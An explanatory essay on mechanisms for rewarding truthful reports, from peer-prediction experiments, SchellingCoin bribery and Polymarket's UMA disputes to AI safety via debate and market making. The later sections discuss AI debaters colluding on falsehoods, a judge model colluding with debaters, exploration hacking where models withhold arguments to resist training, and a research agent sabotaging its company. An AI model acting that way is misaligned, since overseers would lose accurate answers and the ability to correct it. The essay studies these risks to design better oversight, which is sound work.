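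To pay two judges, the rule divides the questions into two batches. In each batch, both judges call *a* answers correct and *d* answers incorrect, and they disagree on *b* answers in one direction and *c* in the other. The batch score is *ad* − *bc*, and the payment is the product of the two batch scores. Suppose each batch has 40 answers and the verdicts divide evenly between correct and incorrect. Honest judges who match 80% of the time score 16 × 16 − 4 × 4 = 240 per batch, while judges who always say "correct" score 0.

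Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is each judge's best strategy whatever the others do. But the proof assumes each judge's verdict depends only on its private opinion of each answer, so it leaves out shared cues. Two judges who follow an irrelevant feature of the answers, such as a confident tone, and match 95% of the time would score 19 × 19 − 1 × 1 = 360 per batch. An honest judge paired with one of them would score about 0.

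They also show that the judges' behaviour settles into an honest equilibrium as they learn from their payments. However, the method keeps each judge close to a reference strategy, and their example of such a strategy is truthful reporting. If the judges start out honest and can't move far from that, the payments don't have to move them out of a dishonest equilibrium.

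## What happened when people were paid to agree on the facts?

We can prove that honesty is an equilibrium, or even the best-paid one, but finding out which equilibrium people reach takes an experiment. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment on this question. They recruited nearly 2,000 players through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

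The players imagined that they were children trick-or-treating. A group visits a house that is equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the sweets are M&M's, or type B, where 70% are. The rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet at random. A clown then asks every child which sweet they got, and pays each of them according to how their answer compares with the others'.

Groups of three or four played this game together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds. The instructions explained that anyone could claim either sweet and that the clown couldn't check. Players received $1 plus their average payment per round. The researchers tested four payment rules:

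| What the clown rewards | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all always name the same sweet | Games that settled on fixed answers | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching another player, with more for M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
| Matching another player on either sweet | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
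| Matching exactly two of the three others | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% | None |
| The same, with very low pay when all four agree | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

Under the first rule, the share of groups in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46% in 20 rounds. No other equilibrium paid as much, which explains the rise. Under the second rule, both sweets paid the same, yet groups strongly favoured gummy bears. A child has a 55% chance of getting a gummy bear, and players wrote afterwards that they had deliberately coordinated on the sweet that others were more likely to have. Claiming gummy bears, rather than telling the truth, was their focal point in Schelling's sense.

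The last two rules made unanimous answers unattractive, and few groups settled on them, but no group settled on honesty instead. Under the third rule, more than half of the players answered almost at random. Kong and colleagues suggest that the number of equilibria may partly explain why people in this experiment were often dishonest. Under the fourth rule, a group could earn more than twice as much as an honest one if three players claimed M&M's and one claimed gummy bears, and they took turns being the one. They would then earn $1.15 each on average, but players actually averaged $0.57.

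Another 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two thirds of them were honest throughout. Under the first, third and fourth rules, only about 15% to 20% of players were honest throughout. If two thirds of individuals are honest, about 30% of groups of three should be entirely honest, which is still far more than 5%.

The payments may not explain the whole difference, since the flat-fee players never saw anyone else's claims. Being honest also took no effort, because players only had to report a sweet they could see. Gao and colleagues think that peer prediction may be more useful when finding the true answer is hard work and a flat fee would reward guessing.

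The game was also a harsh test of truth as a focal point, because two honest players would match only 63% of the time. Two children at the same house can get different sweets, whereas people who look up the same exchange rate should nearly always match.

### SchellingCoin

Vitalik Buterin designed SchellingCoin for public facts of this kind. A program on the Ethereum blockchain can't look up a price for itself, so it asks its users:

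1. Each user submits a sealed report. This is a hash, a short code that the user computes from the price and their own Ethereum address.
2. In the next block of transactions, the users reveal their prices, and the program checks them against the codes.
3. The program sorts the prices and pays the same reward to everyone between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

Sealing the reports stops users from waiting to copy each other, but someone can still announce a vote in advance. Buterin recognised that anyone with more than half the votes could set the price, and that someone with 49% could announce a false price and win over others who were afraid of being left out. In theory, even a user with 1% could do this by offering a tiny bonus to everyone who joined in. He thought this absurd in practice, because it is very hard to get everyone to abandon an established focal point at once.

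He also worried about smaller lies. If many users would profit from a slightly higher price, each could report slightly more than the true price and still expect to be in the middle half, as long as the others did the same.

### A bribe that costs nothing

Ten months later, Andrew Miller devised a more serious attack, which Buterin (2015) analysed in *The P + epsilon Attack*. Suppose users vote on a yes-or-no question and everyone who votes with the majority earns a reward, P. An attacker who wants the false answer to win makes a binding promise that, if the true answer wins, they will pay everyone who voted for the false one P plus a little extra, ε. If the false answer wins, the attacker pays nothing.

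| | Most others vote for the true answer | Most others vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| **You vote for the true answer** | P | 0 |
| **You vote for the false answer, without the bribe** | 0 | P |
| **You vote for the false answer, with the bribe** | P + ε | P |

The bribe makes voting for the false answer a dominant strategy, meaning that it pays more whatever the others do. If everyone therefore votes for the false answer, it wins and the attacker owes nothing. The attacker still needs enough money to make the promise believable. With 1,000 voters, a reward of $10 and an extra $1, the attacker would owe at most $5,489, if 499 people took the bribe and the truth still won.

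In the earlier examples, a liar had to be fairly confident that its partner would lie too. With the bribe, even a voter who is certain that everyone else will be honest does better by voting for the falsehood.

Buterin considered several fixes. One is to let the next round of voting decide who earned a reward in this round, so that the attacker has to corrupt every later round too. But if voters expect the attacker to pay for a corrupt result in some distant round, they have a reason to cooperate in all the rounds before it. A simpler fix is to make voters put down large deposits, and to take more from the losing side the closer the vote is. The attacker then has to offer a bribe larger than the deposit, which is still possible for someone with a great deal of money.

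Voters could also try to make the attacker pay by splitting their votes. If 51% vote for the truth and 49% for the falsehood, the truth wins and the attacker has to pay the 49%. However, each of the 51% would earn more by switching sides, and once enough of them do, the falsehood wins.

Bitcoin has the same weakness. The miners who maintain its record of transactions earn new coins only if they work on the version that wins, so an attacker could bribe them in the same way. Bitcoin has survived anyway, perhaps because some miners are altruistic enough to make an attacker doubt that the bribe will work. Buterin concluded that Schelling schemes may also work in practice "even if they are not perfectly sound in theory".

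### How UMA settles bets on Polymarket

A similar scheme now settles real bets. Polymarket is a prediction market, where users buy shares that pay $1 if a given event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When users of its international site dispute whether the event happened, the decision can pass to people who hold a cryptocurrency token called UMA. The usual process has four steps:

1. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond, typically $750 according to the trading site NexusFi.
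2. If nobody objects within a set period, often two hours, the answer stands.
3. Anyone who objects puts up a bond of their own. The first objection cancels the proposal and starts a new round.
4. A second objection sends the question to UMA holders. They cast sealed votes, and holders with more tokens have more votes.

According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the vote takes two to four days and incorrect voters lose some of their tokens. The vote alone determines which answer counts as correct, so the penalty falls on the minority, as in SchellingCoin. UMA's designers intended buying enough tokens to control a vote to cost more than anyone could gain from it, but the bribe analysis shows that an attacker may not need to buy any tokens.

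Disputes are rare. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1%. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that users had disputed 558 of 140,582 Polymarket events by October 2025, or 0.4%. The disputed markets had attracted about $972 million in total trading, so some were very large.

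Polymarket had more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026 by early June, more than in all of 2025, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026). Trading was also growing quickly, so the share of markets that end in dispute may not have risen.

A dispute rate of only 1% suggests that people can usually agree when the answer is public, such as the result of a football match. A false proposal is then easy to spot and puts the proposer's bond at risk. The rate doesn't show that 99% of answers are right, because people may not risk $750 to correct an error in a small market, and some disputed answers are correct. Polymarket's record also provides much less evidence about questions that nobody can look up, which are the ones an overseer of AI systems most needs help with.

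### Concentrated votes and voters with a stake

In March 2025, Polymarket ran a market, with about $7 million of trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. UMA's voters settled it as "Yes", although the two governments didn't sign a deal until 30 April. The press reported at the time that one holder had cast about five million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its clarification of the rules, but refused refunds on the grounds that this wasn't a market failure.

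A quarter of the votes can't win alone, so many other voters must have chosen "Yes" too. Some may have believed it was the right answer, while others may have expected it to win and wanted to avoid the penalty for being in the minority. Buterin feared that one large voter could sway the rest in this second way.

Voting power in UMA is often concentrated. The Wall Street Journal investigated UMA in May 2026 and found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets, according to The Defiant. Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard* showed, partway through one vote, that 17 of the 332 voters held about 94% of the tokens committed by then.

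Voters may also have money on the result. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the Journal found some people ruling on disputed bets had bet in the same markets. The Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, and in about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a stake in the outcome.

A large bet can easily outweigh the penalty for losing a vote. In a market on whether the company Strategy would sell bitcoin, one trader had bet $19,610 and stood to receive about $200,000 if the answer was "Yes". A UMA holder with a bet like that would have a strong reason to vote "Yes" whatever the facts. Still, a stake doesn't prove that anyone voted dishonestly, and one voter with a small bet may make no difference.

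### Questions that honest people read differently

The market on whether Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May became one of the largest disputes of 2026, with more than $60 million of trading. On 1 June, the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. The dispute was over whether a sale in May counted if the public only learned of it in June. The sale itself was not in doubt, and versions of the market with later deadlines settled as "Yes" without a dispute.

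Users twice challenged a proposed answer of "No", which sent the question to UMA's voters. Polymarket couldn't overrule them, but it told them in a published note that confirmation after the deadline didn't count. The vote ended in "No" on 3 June.

Two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket in New York on 3 July, as The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports. They argue that Strategy's disclosure proved the sale under the original rules, and that Polymarket changed those rules by requiring public confirmation before the deadline. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) reports that they also want an injunction and triple damages, and that Polymarket had not yet responded publicly. *Strange Judges* points out that the company's terms of use disclaim responsibility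 for disputes about how markets resolve.

A $345 million market on peace with Iran ran into a similar problem that June. The rules required a "permanent" peace deal, and *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported a dispute over whether an interim agreement was enough. A year earlier, traders had argued over whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn a suit to a NATO summit. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, but no tie, and some traders objected that the jacket and trousers didn't match. UMA's voters decided it wasn't a suit. Many traders were furious, but UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

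Which wording will lead to a dispute is hard to predict. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules and dates of markets and asked which markets users would later dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that disputes depend more on events, such as conflicting reports or late confirmation, than on how clear the rules look. For example, "Sells any bitcoin by 31 May" probably seemed clear until the sale and its announcement fell on opposite sides of the deadline.

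Polymarket can add clarifications to a market after it opens. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications, most of which came before anyone had proposed an answer. The timing matters because a clarification that arrives during a dispute can decide who wins.

### Which of these problems would AI systems have?

Ambiguous wording would affect AI systems in much the same way. When a question is as vague as whether a program is "safe", a system that expects to lose its reward for disagreeing with another system has to guess which reading the other will choose. It may well choose the one the overseer seems to favour. Polymarket's note in the Strategy dispute gave voters a similar cue. Even voters who read the rules differently had a reason to follow it if they expected others to. Voters don't always follow such cues, and in the Ukraine market they voted against Polymarket's clarification.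 An overseer can reduce the problem by asking systems to explain how they understood the question, and by not penalising disagreements that come from different readings.

An AI system can also have a stake in the answer, for example when it judges code it wrote or a question that affects whether its developer keeps using it. Investigators could link UMA voters to their bets through public records, but there is no such record of an AI system's goals. It is therefore safer for the overseer to choose systems that had no part in the work they are judging, although copies of the system that did the work may share its interests.

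Buying votes is less of a concern, because the overseer decides how many answers each system can give. But an overseer can concentrate voting power by accident. If nine of ten answers come from copies of one model, that model's mistakes will determine the result, even if the overseer counts the votes fairly.

Replacing human voters with language models wouldn't remove these problems. Wen and colleagues asked five models with web search to settle 259 past disputes using only information from before UMA's decision. The best model matched the final result 90% of the time. This shows that a model can often predict or reproduce people's decisions, but not that those decisions were right. For example, a model that matched UMA's vote on the Ukraine minerals deal would have been wrong.

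A bribe like Miller's works only if someone can promise the voters something they want and convince them that the promise is binding. During training, an outsider normally can't change an AI system's rewards. The danger is greater for systems in use, if they have lasting goals and can make agreements with people or other systems. Keeping them from communicating would help, because the offer of a bribe couldn't reach them.

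Repetition is probably a greater concern in training. The players in the Halloween game needed only 20 rounds to abandon honesty for an answer that paid better, and an AI system may answer thousands of similar questions. It can learn from its rewards which of its answers tend to match those of other systems, even if it never sees theirs. Gao and colleagues wanted to test whether people would behave differently if they had new partners each round. An overseer could run the same test on AI systems with fairly little effort before relying on their agreement.

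## How much does AI debate depend on truth being focal?

SchellingCoin and UMA reward people for giving the same answer as others, while debate rewards an AI system for beating another one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer.
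2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge decides which debater said the most useful true thing.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

After training, the overseer can use a debater's opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

In one example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument, rather than every consideration for and against each place. That is enough if both debaters are strong, because each would have chosen a better line if there were one.

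Debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, but they describe a case where it clearly holds. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and how many are in each half of that range. If her overall total is false, at least one of the half totals must be false too, or they won't add up. Bob points to a false one, Alice has to split that range in half again, and after about 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

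Both debate and the focal-point argument assume that lying is difficult, but for different reasons. In the focal-point argument, a lying oracle has to guess which lie the other oracles will tell. In debate, a liar's opponent gains by exposing the lie, which would be a problem for the liar even if it knew exactly what the opponent was going to say.

### Why the debaters have nothing to coordinate on

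Suppose again that a program has a security flaw and that systems A and B both know it. This time they debate. If they give different answers, the judge sides with the honest one 70% of the time. If they give the same answer, the judge tosses a coin. The table shows each debater's chance of winning, with A's first.

| | B answers "flaw" (true) | B answers "no flaw" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| **A answers "flaw" (true)** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3 |
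| **A answers "no flaw" (false)** | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A does better by telling the truth whatever B does, so A doesn't need to predict B. Even if A is certain that B will lie, honesty raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. When the overseer rewarded matching answers, the same certainty made lying the better choice. "Both false" is therefore no longer an equilibrium. But A still needs to predict the judge, because if the judge sided with the honest debater only 30% of the time, each debater would do better by lying whatever the other did.

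Real debates offer far more strategies than this and can have many equilibria. By von Neumann's theorem, they still don't create a coordination problem, because debate is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. The proof is short. Let u(s, t) be A's payoff when A plays s and B plays t. A wants this number to be high and B wants it to be low. If (s, t) and (s′, t′) are both equilibria, then

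u(s, t) ≤ u(s, t′) ≤ u(s′, t′) ≤ u(s′, t) ≤ u(s, t).

Each step follows from the definition of an equilibrium. The first, for example, holds because B can't push A's payoff below u(s, t) while A plays s. The chain begins and ends with the same payoff, so all the payoffs in it are equal. This makes (s, t′) an equilibrium too, because s already earns A the most it can get against t′, and t′ already holds A to the least it can get when playing s. So neither player loses anything if A prepares for one equilibrium and B for another.

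This result means that every equilibrium has the same payoff, but different equilibria can still produce different answers. If the judge in the table were right only half the time, every cell would be an equilibrium with the same payoff, and the debaters could settle on the truth or on whichever falsehood came to mind first. Irving and colleagues therefore hope for the stronger result that both debaters try to tell the truth in every equilibrium.

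### When is honesty an optimal strategy?

Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a mathematical model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* to find out when this hope is justified. They call a debate "truth-promoting" if every equilibrium leads to the true answer.

Their simplest version is called feature debate. The world consists of a long list of features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Both debaters know all the features. They take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. The judge could check a feature, so the debaters never lie about one, but they can choose which ones to leave out. The judge starts with correct probabilities and updates them correctly. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief gets the higher score.

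The debate is truth-promoting if the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them without the other's help. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the worst-case outcome is a completely wrong answer.

Some questions put the honest debater at a disadvantage. Suppose a program has ten parts, each equally likely to be sound or flawed, and all ten are sound. A debater who says so needs ten turns to prove it. With only five turns, it can show that five parts are sound while its opponent talks about something irrelevant. The judge then puts the chance that the other five are all sound at 1 in 32, or about 3%.

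Other debates are unstable. If the question is whether the number of flawed parts is odd or even, the judge can only guess until the debaters have revealed the last part. If flaws are rare, the judge may instead be confident after every turn and change sides each time a debater reveals another flaw.

A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest debater has to use a turn to explain the solution, and the dishonest one can repeat this until the judge runs out of patience.

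Debate works better when each argument is independent evidence. The judge's odds are then the starting odds multiplied by the strength of each argument, so each debater presents its strongest arguments. There is only one equilibrium answer, and it doesn't matter who goes first. But that answer can still be wrong. Suppose the odds start even, the true answer has ten arguments that each double the odds in its favour, and the false answer has two that each cut those odds to an eighth. A judge who heard all twelve arguments would put the odds at 16 to 1 for the true answer, but after hearing only two from each side, the judge puts them at 16 to 1 against it.

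Kovařík and Carey also suggest a test that an overseer can run without knowing the right answer. If the debaters' scores change a lot when they swap who speaks first, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

### What should a judge make of silence?

Unlike the judge in feature debate, who never has to take a debater's word for anything, a human judge often has to decide whether to believe a claim that nobody disputed. Abram Demski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, considered a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a long list. The debaters should be able to keep halving the list, as Alice and Bob did with the primes. For 1,024 numbers, that takes at most ten rounds.

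But suppose the judge votes for whichever answer seems more likely. A judge who distrusts the debaters learns almost nothing from their claims about half the list, so a debater gains nothing by making them. A judge who trusts the first debater, because it chose its answer first, has little reason to listen to the second. In Demski's parody of such a debate, the first debater says the sum is 92, refuses to explain, and wins because first debaters are usually honest.

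Paul Christiano, who helped invent debate, replied that the judge should assume a debater could have defended any unchallenged claim in the time remaining. When no time is left, the other debater's silence isn't evidence either way, and the judge has to guess. Under the rules OpenAI used in its 2019 debate experiments, when the debaters disagreed about a smaller claim, the whole debate moved to that claim, and the judge decided the result on that claim alone.

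Focal points also matter here because the judge and the debaters have to interpret silence in the same way. If the judge treats silence as acceptance, debaters have a reason to challenge false claims, and silence becomes evidence that a claim is sound. Debaters have no reason to challenge anything if the judge ignores silence, and the judge then learns nothing from it. Either expectation can sustain itself, much as in a coordination game. The overseer can announce the convention in advance, which is far easier than controlling which falsehoods two systems find obvious. Judges will find the convention harder to keep early in training, when the debaters haven't yet learned to challenge bad claims and silence means very little.

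The researcher Vanessa Kosoy preferred that judges give their honest opinion. If the judge thinks the two answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being right, the first debater earns p₁ − p₂ and the second earns p₂ − p₁. This scoring needs no convention about silence as long as the judge can follow the whole argument. Demski objected that debate is supposed to work even when the full argument is too long for anyone to read, and Kosoy was sceptical of that goal.

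Debaters can also exploit knowing when the debate will end. A debater with the last turn can say something indefensible without facing a reply, and doing so in the turn before is nearly as safe. Demski suggested ending each debate at a random moment.

### When both debaters give the same answer

Developers may use the same neural network for both debaters, so the two will often give the same answer. If both say "no flaw", they tie, and the verdict doesn't improve the answer. According to the table, either could then gain by switching to the truth, but training can reinforce that switch only if one of them tries it. So a false answer that the network tends to give can persist for a long time even though it isn't an equilibrium.

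Breaking ties in favour of the first debater would push the second to say something different. But once the first has given the best answer, the second has to lie, and judges may learn to distrust it. The AI researcher Rohin Shah suggested sampling new answers until the debaters disagree, or giving them a bonus for variety that shrinks as training goes on. Kosoy pointed out that a learning algorithm need not stop at a tie and can keep looking for something better. For yes-or-no questions, the overseer can avoid ties by assigning one side to each debater, though the debaters then don't choose whether to tell the truth.

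*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a related failure, in which committing to the same answer at the start makes the evidence uninformative. It proposes delaying the commitment until all the evidence has been presented.

Shared weights are more dangerous if the debaters also share a goal. Suppose each gains an extra *g* when both give the false answer, perhaps because both want the overseer to release the program. The game is then no longer zero-sum. If the judge sides with an honest debater with probability *h*, A does better by lying when it thinks B's chance of lying is above

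(*h* − ½) / *g*.

With *h* = 0.7 and *g* = 0.4, the threshold is 50%. Both honesty and lying are now equilibria, and A has to guess which one B expects, just as the oracles did. A better judge can remove the problem. With *h* = 0.9 and the same *g*, lying is never better for A, even if A is certain that B will lie.

### Scoring that isn't zero-sum

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), Demski later proposed a scoring rule that deliberately makes debate non-zero-sum. The judge evaluates each statement as the debaters make it. A debater who convincingly refutes the previous statement earns 1 point, and the debater who made that statement loses 2. A debater who concedes earns 0.

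The larger penalty is meant to make losing debaters concede. A debater who makes a false but convincing rebuttal gains 1 point immediately and loses 2 if the opponent refutes it, so lying raises the debater's expected score only if the chance of a refutation is below 50%. With a 1-point penalty, which would make the game zero-sum, lying would raise the expected score whenever there was any chance that the opponent wouldn't refute it.

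Shah objected that the same penalty can protect a liar. Suppose the first debater opens with a lie. The second could expose it and gain 1 point, but would lose 2 if the first replied with a convincing falsehood. If the second thinks such a reply is more likely than not, it does better to concede, and the lie stands. If it expects the first to concede, it exposes the lie. The result depends on what each debater expects of the other, so this version of debate does need honesty to be focal. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem and acknowledged that the case for abandoning zero-sum scoring was weak.

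Vojtěch Kovařík, quoted in the same essay, gives another reason to keep debate fully adversarial. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Mentioning it would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but not if it means that both debaters lose.

Demski called the honest equilibrium of zero-sum debate "extremely weak" if a clever debater can always find a convincing reply, even to the truth. In that case, a debater who has run out of honest arguments loses nothing by switching to dishonest ones, and whoever speaks last may win. Shah replied that honesty wins outright when some true arguments have no convincing rebuttal and the debate is long enough to reach them.

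Shah argued that if every argument can be convincingly rebutted, no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes true statements from false ones. Peer prediction has a similar relabelling symmetry, where payments based only on whether reports match can't separate honest reports from reversed ones. To break the symmetry in debate, true claims must be at least somewhat easier to defend to the judge than false ones. Demski still hoped that training would favour honesty if true rebuttals were easier to find than false ones.

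### Market making

Evan Hubinger proposed a variant of debate in *AI safety via market making* (2020). One model, the market maker, predicts what a person will think about a question after hearing all the arguments. A second model, the trader, produces whatever argument will move the person's opinion furthest from that prediction. The market maker then predicts again, and the two continue until its predictions stop changing. After training, the overseer keeps only the market maker.

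The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets, where a trader can change what a person believes and bet on the result. If the market price is 40% and some argument would leave the person 90% sure, the trader can buy shares, make the argument and profit. A price that has stopped moving suggests no remaining argument would change the person's mind.

In market making, as in debate, the models don't have to agree on a focal answer, because the person's final opinion determines both of their scores. But an opinion that no argument can shift may still be wrong. Hubinger acknowledges that market making could reach deceptive equilibria, in which false arguments convince people more than true ones.

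A person in this scheme also has to reach the right answer, whereas a debate judge only has to say which of two answers is better. This makes long calculations difficult. A person who can add only two numbers at a time would need to hear every number on a list to find its sum. The trader could save time by citing the market maker's own predictions about shorter lists, but wrong predictions can then support each other. For example, "2 + 5 = 8" seems to justify "8 − 5 = 2", and vice versa. A consistent set of false answers could therefore be stable, which brings back the problem of choosing between several equilibria.

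*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version with language models. The same model played both roles, and its predictions as market maker replaced a person's opinion. It gave an answer with a probability, read an argument intended to change that probability, and answered again. The process stopped after ten answers, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The researchers then compared the final answer with the first.

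The experiment covered 16 models and used questions about facts, ethics and common sense. The Qwen models improved most, by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points on each set of questions. The GPT models ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of about 3. On TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, 13 of the 16 models improved, and Llama 70B gained 17 points. So an argument against a model's first answer can sometimes correct a misconception, even when the argument comes from a copy of the same model.

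The experiment doesn't show that market making rewards honesty, because the researchers prompted the models but didn't train them. Gho and colleagues also assumed that the models in both roles would act in good faith. A trader trained on its rewards might learn that misleading arguments move the market maker further. Some of the gain may have come just from giving each model more chances to think.

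### Judges who are wrong and flaws nobody can find

Debate can fail even when the scoring is zero-sum if the judge shares a popular misconception. If the judge is convinced that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and no argument will change that, both debaters do best by agreeing with the judge. They don't need to coordinate, because each only has to know what the judge believes.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) looks for a partial solution. It assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small share, ε, of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to show that it's false. Bob may choose a rule that selects up to a share ε of the questions that might go to the human judge, and replace the judge's answers to those questions with his own. If the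 debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size. An argument that depends on one human judgement will usually fail, while one that reaches its conclusion by several independent routes may succeed.

The value of ε depends on which questions the overseer counts. Judges might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask, yet wrong on almost every question in a debate if the debaters have learned to steer towards that 1%. A commenter raised the opposite problem, which is that all the questions on one topic may make up far less than 1% of the total, so Bob could reject every one of them and leave Alice with no way to prove anything.

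The same commenter doubted that anyone could measure ε without known answers to compare with the judges' answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time can check some of the judgements. The overseer could also raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, and then lower it slightly. This second method gives about as much protection as useful progress allows, which may not be enough.

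Even a good judge can't help if neither debater can find the flaw in an argument. Researchers call such arguments obfuscated. A dishonest debater might break the argument for a false claim into hundreds of plausible steps, knowing that one must be wrong but not which one. Its opponent knows this too, but can't point to the mistake.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a form of debate designed to avoid this problem. One system, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover then chooses the one where it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough for a person to check. The estimator only has to give reasonable probabilities, not find the flaw. The designers prove that this rewards honesty in equilibrium, provided that conclusions don't depend on tiny changes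 in those probabilities. When this condition fails, the method should still discourage dishonesty, but it may not produce a useful answer.

### What a safety case assumes instead

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to sabotage it. Their argument has four parts:

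1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
4. The company can tolerate that many errors.

The argument doesn't require the debaters to expect honesty from each other. Its second part covers every equilibrium that training might approach, so it wouldn't matter which one the debaters found obvious. The argument relies on other assumptions, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody could make a strong version of it yet.

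One assumption behind debate is that the debaters try every strategy that would earn them much more reward. A system trying to avoid being changed by training might deliberately withhold some good arguments. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Suppose two copies of a model can both raise an objection that would expose a false answer, but neither ever does. Their scores would stay level and training would seem to have finished. This tacit agreement is fragile because the first copy to use the objection would win, but training can't reward an argument that neither copy makes.

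Buhl and colleagues therefore want "exploration guarantees", evidence that the debaters aren't giving up large rewards. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. They don't know of a reliable method yet. They think exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching the right equilibrium, but they call this mostly a hunch. Training might also fail to reach it for more ordinary reasons.

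The argument also assumes that human judgements reward correct answers often enough. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but biases the judges share won't. Buhl and colleagues limit their case to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements, where they expect less systematic bias. They still think good human input will be one of the hardest parts to secure.

People can't judge every debate, so in practice a model would imitate the human judges. That model might misrepresent what people would say, possibly in collusion with the debaters. The judge would then be another player in the game, and the zero-sum result, which assumes two debaters and a fixed judge, would no longer apply.

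### What have experiments found?

In the first experiment, two AI systems argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. They revealed pixels to a simple classifier, which acted as the judge. Irving and colleagues found that debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The test was favourable to debate because the debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about them.

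According to Buhl and colleagues, experiments with people and language models have since found that debate helps judges when the debaters can see information the judge can't, such as the text a question is about. As of 2025, the benefit hadn't carried over to debates where the judge had nearly as much information as the debaters.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) reports more encouraging results on code and logic problems. Debate improved the judgements of Claude Opus 4.5 when the debater was Opus 4.6, and those of Gemini 3 Flash when the debater was Gemini 3.1 Pro. It didn't help in some pairs of open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B as the judge. In the unsuccessful pairs, the judge either summarised the criticism without engaging with it or was already as good as the critic at telling right answers from wrong ones. A proposed solution followed by one critical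 speech worked as well as a full debate with rebuttals. These results support using AI critics, but provide little evidence for the long exchanges that are supposed to let debate go far beyond what a judge could check alone.

Most experiments assign one debater to the right answer and one to a wrong answer, but a debater can be wrong without lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to measure what the debaters believed. They put 300 questions about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion to four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each question five times, then reworded it, and kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed the same. The models then debated these questions for three turns each, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

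Models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. This is some evidence that lying is harder, but the judge was also a language model and may have been easier to persuade because it held the same beliefs. When GPT-5 compared arguments directly, without a debate, it rated those that went against a model's beliefs higher, particularly for clarity and relevance.

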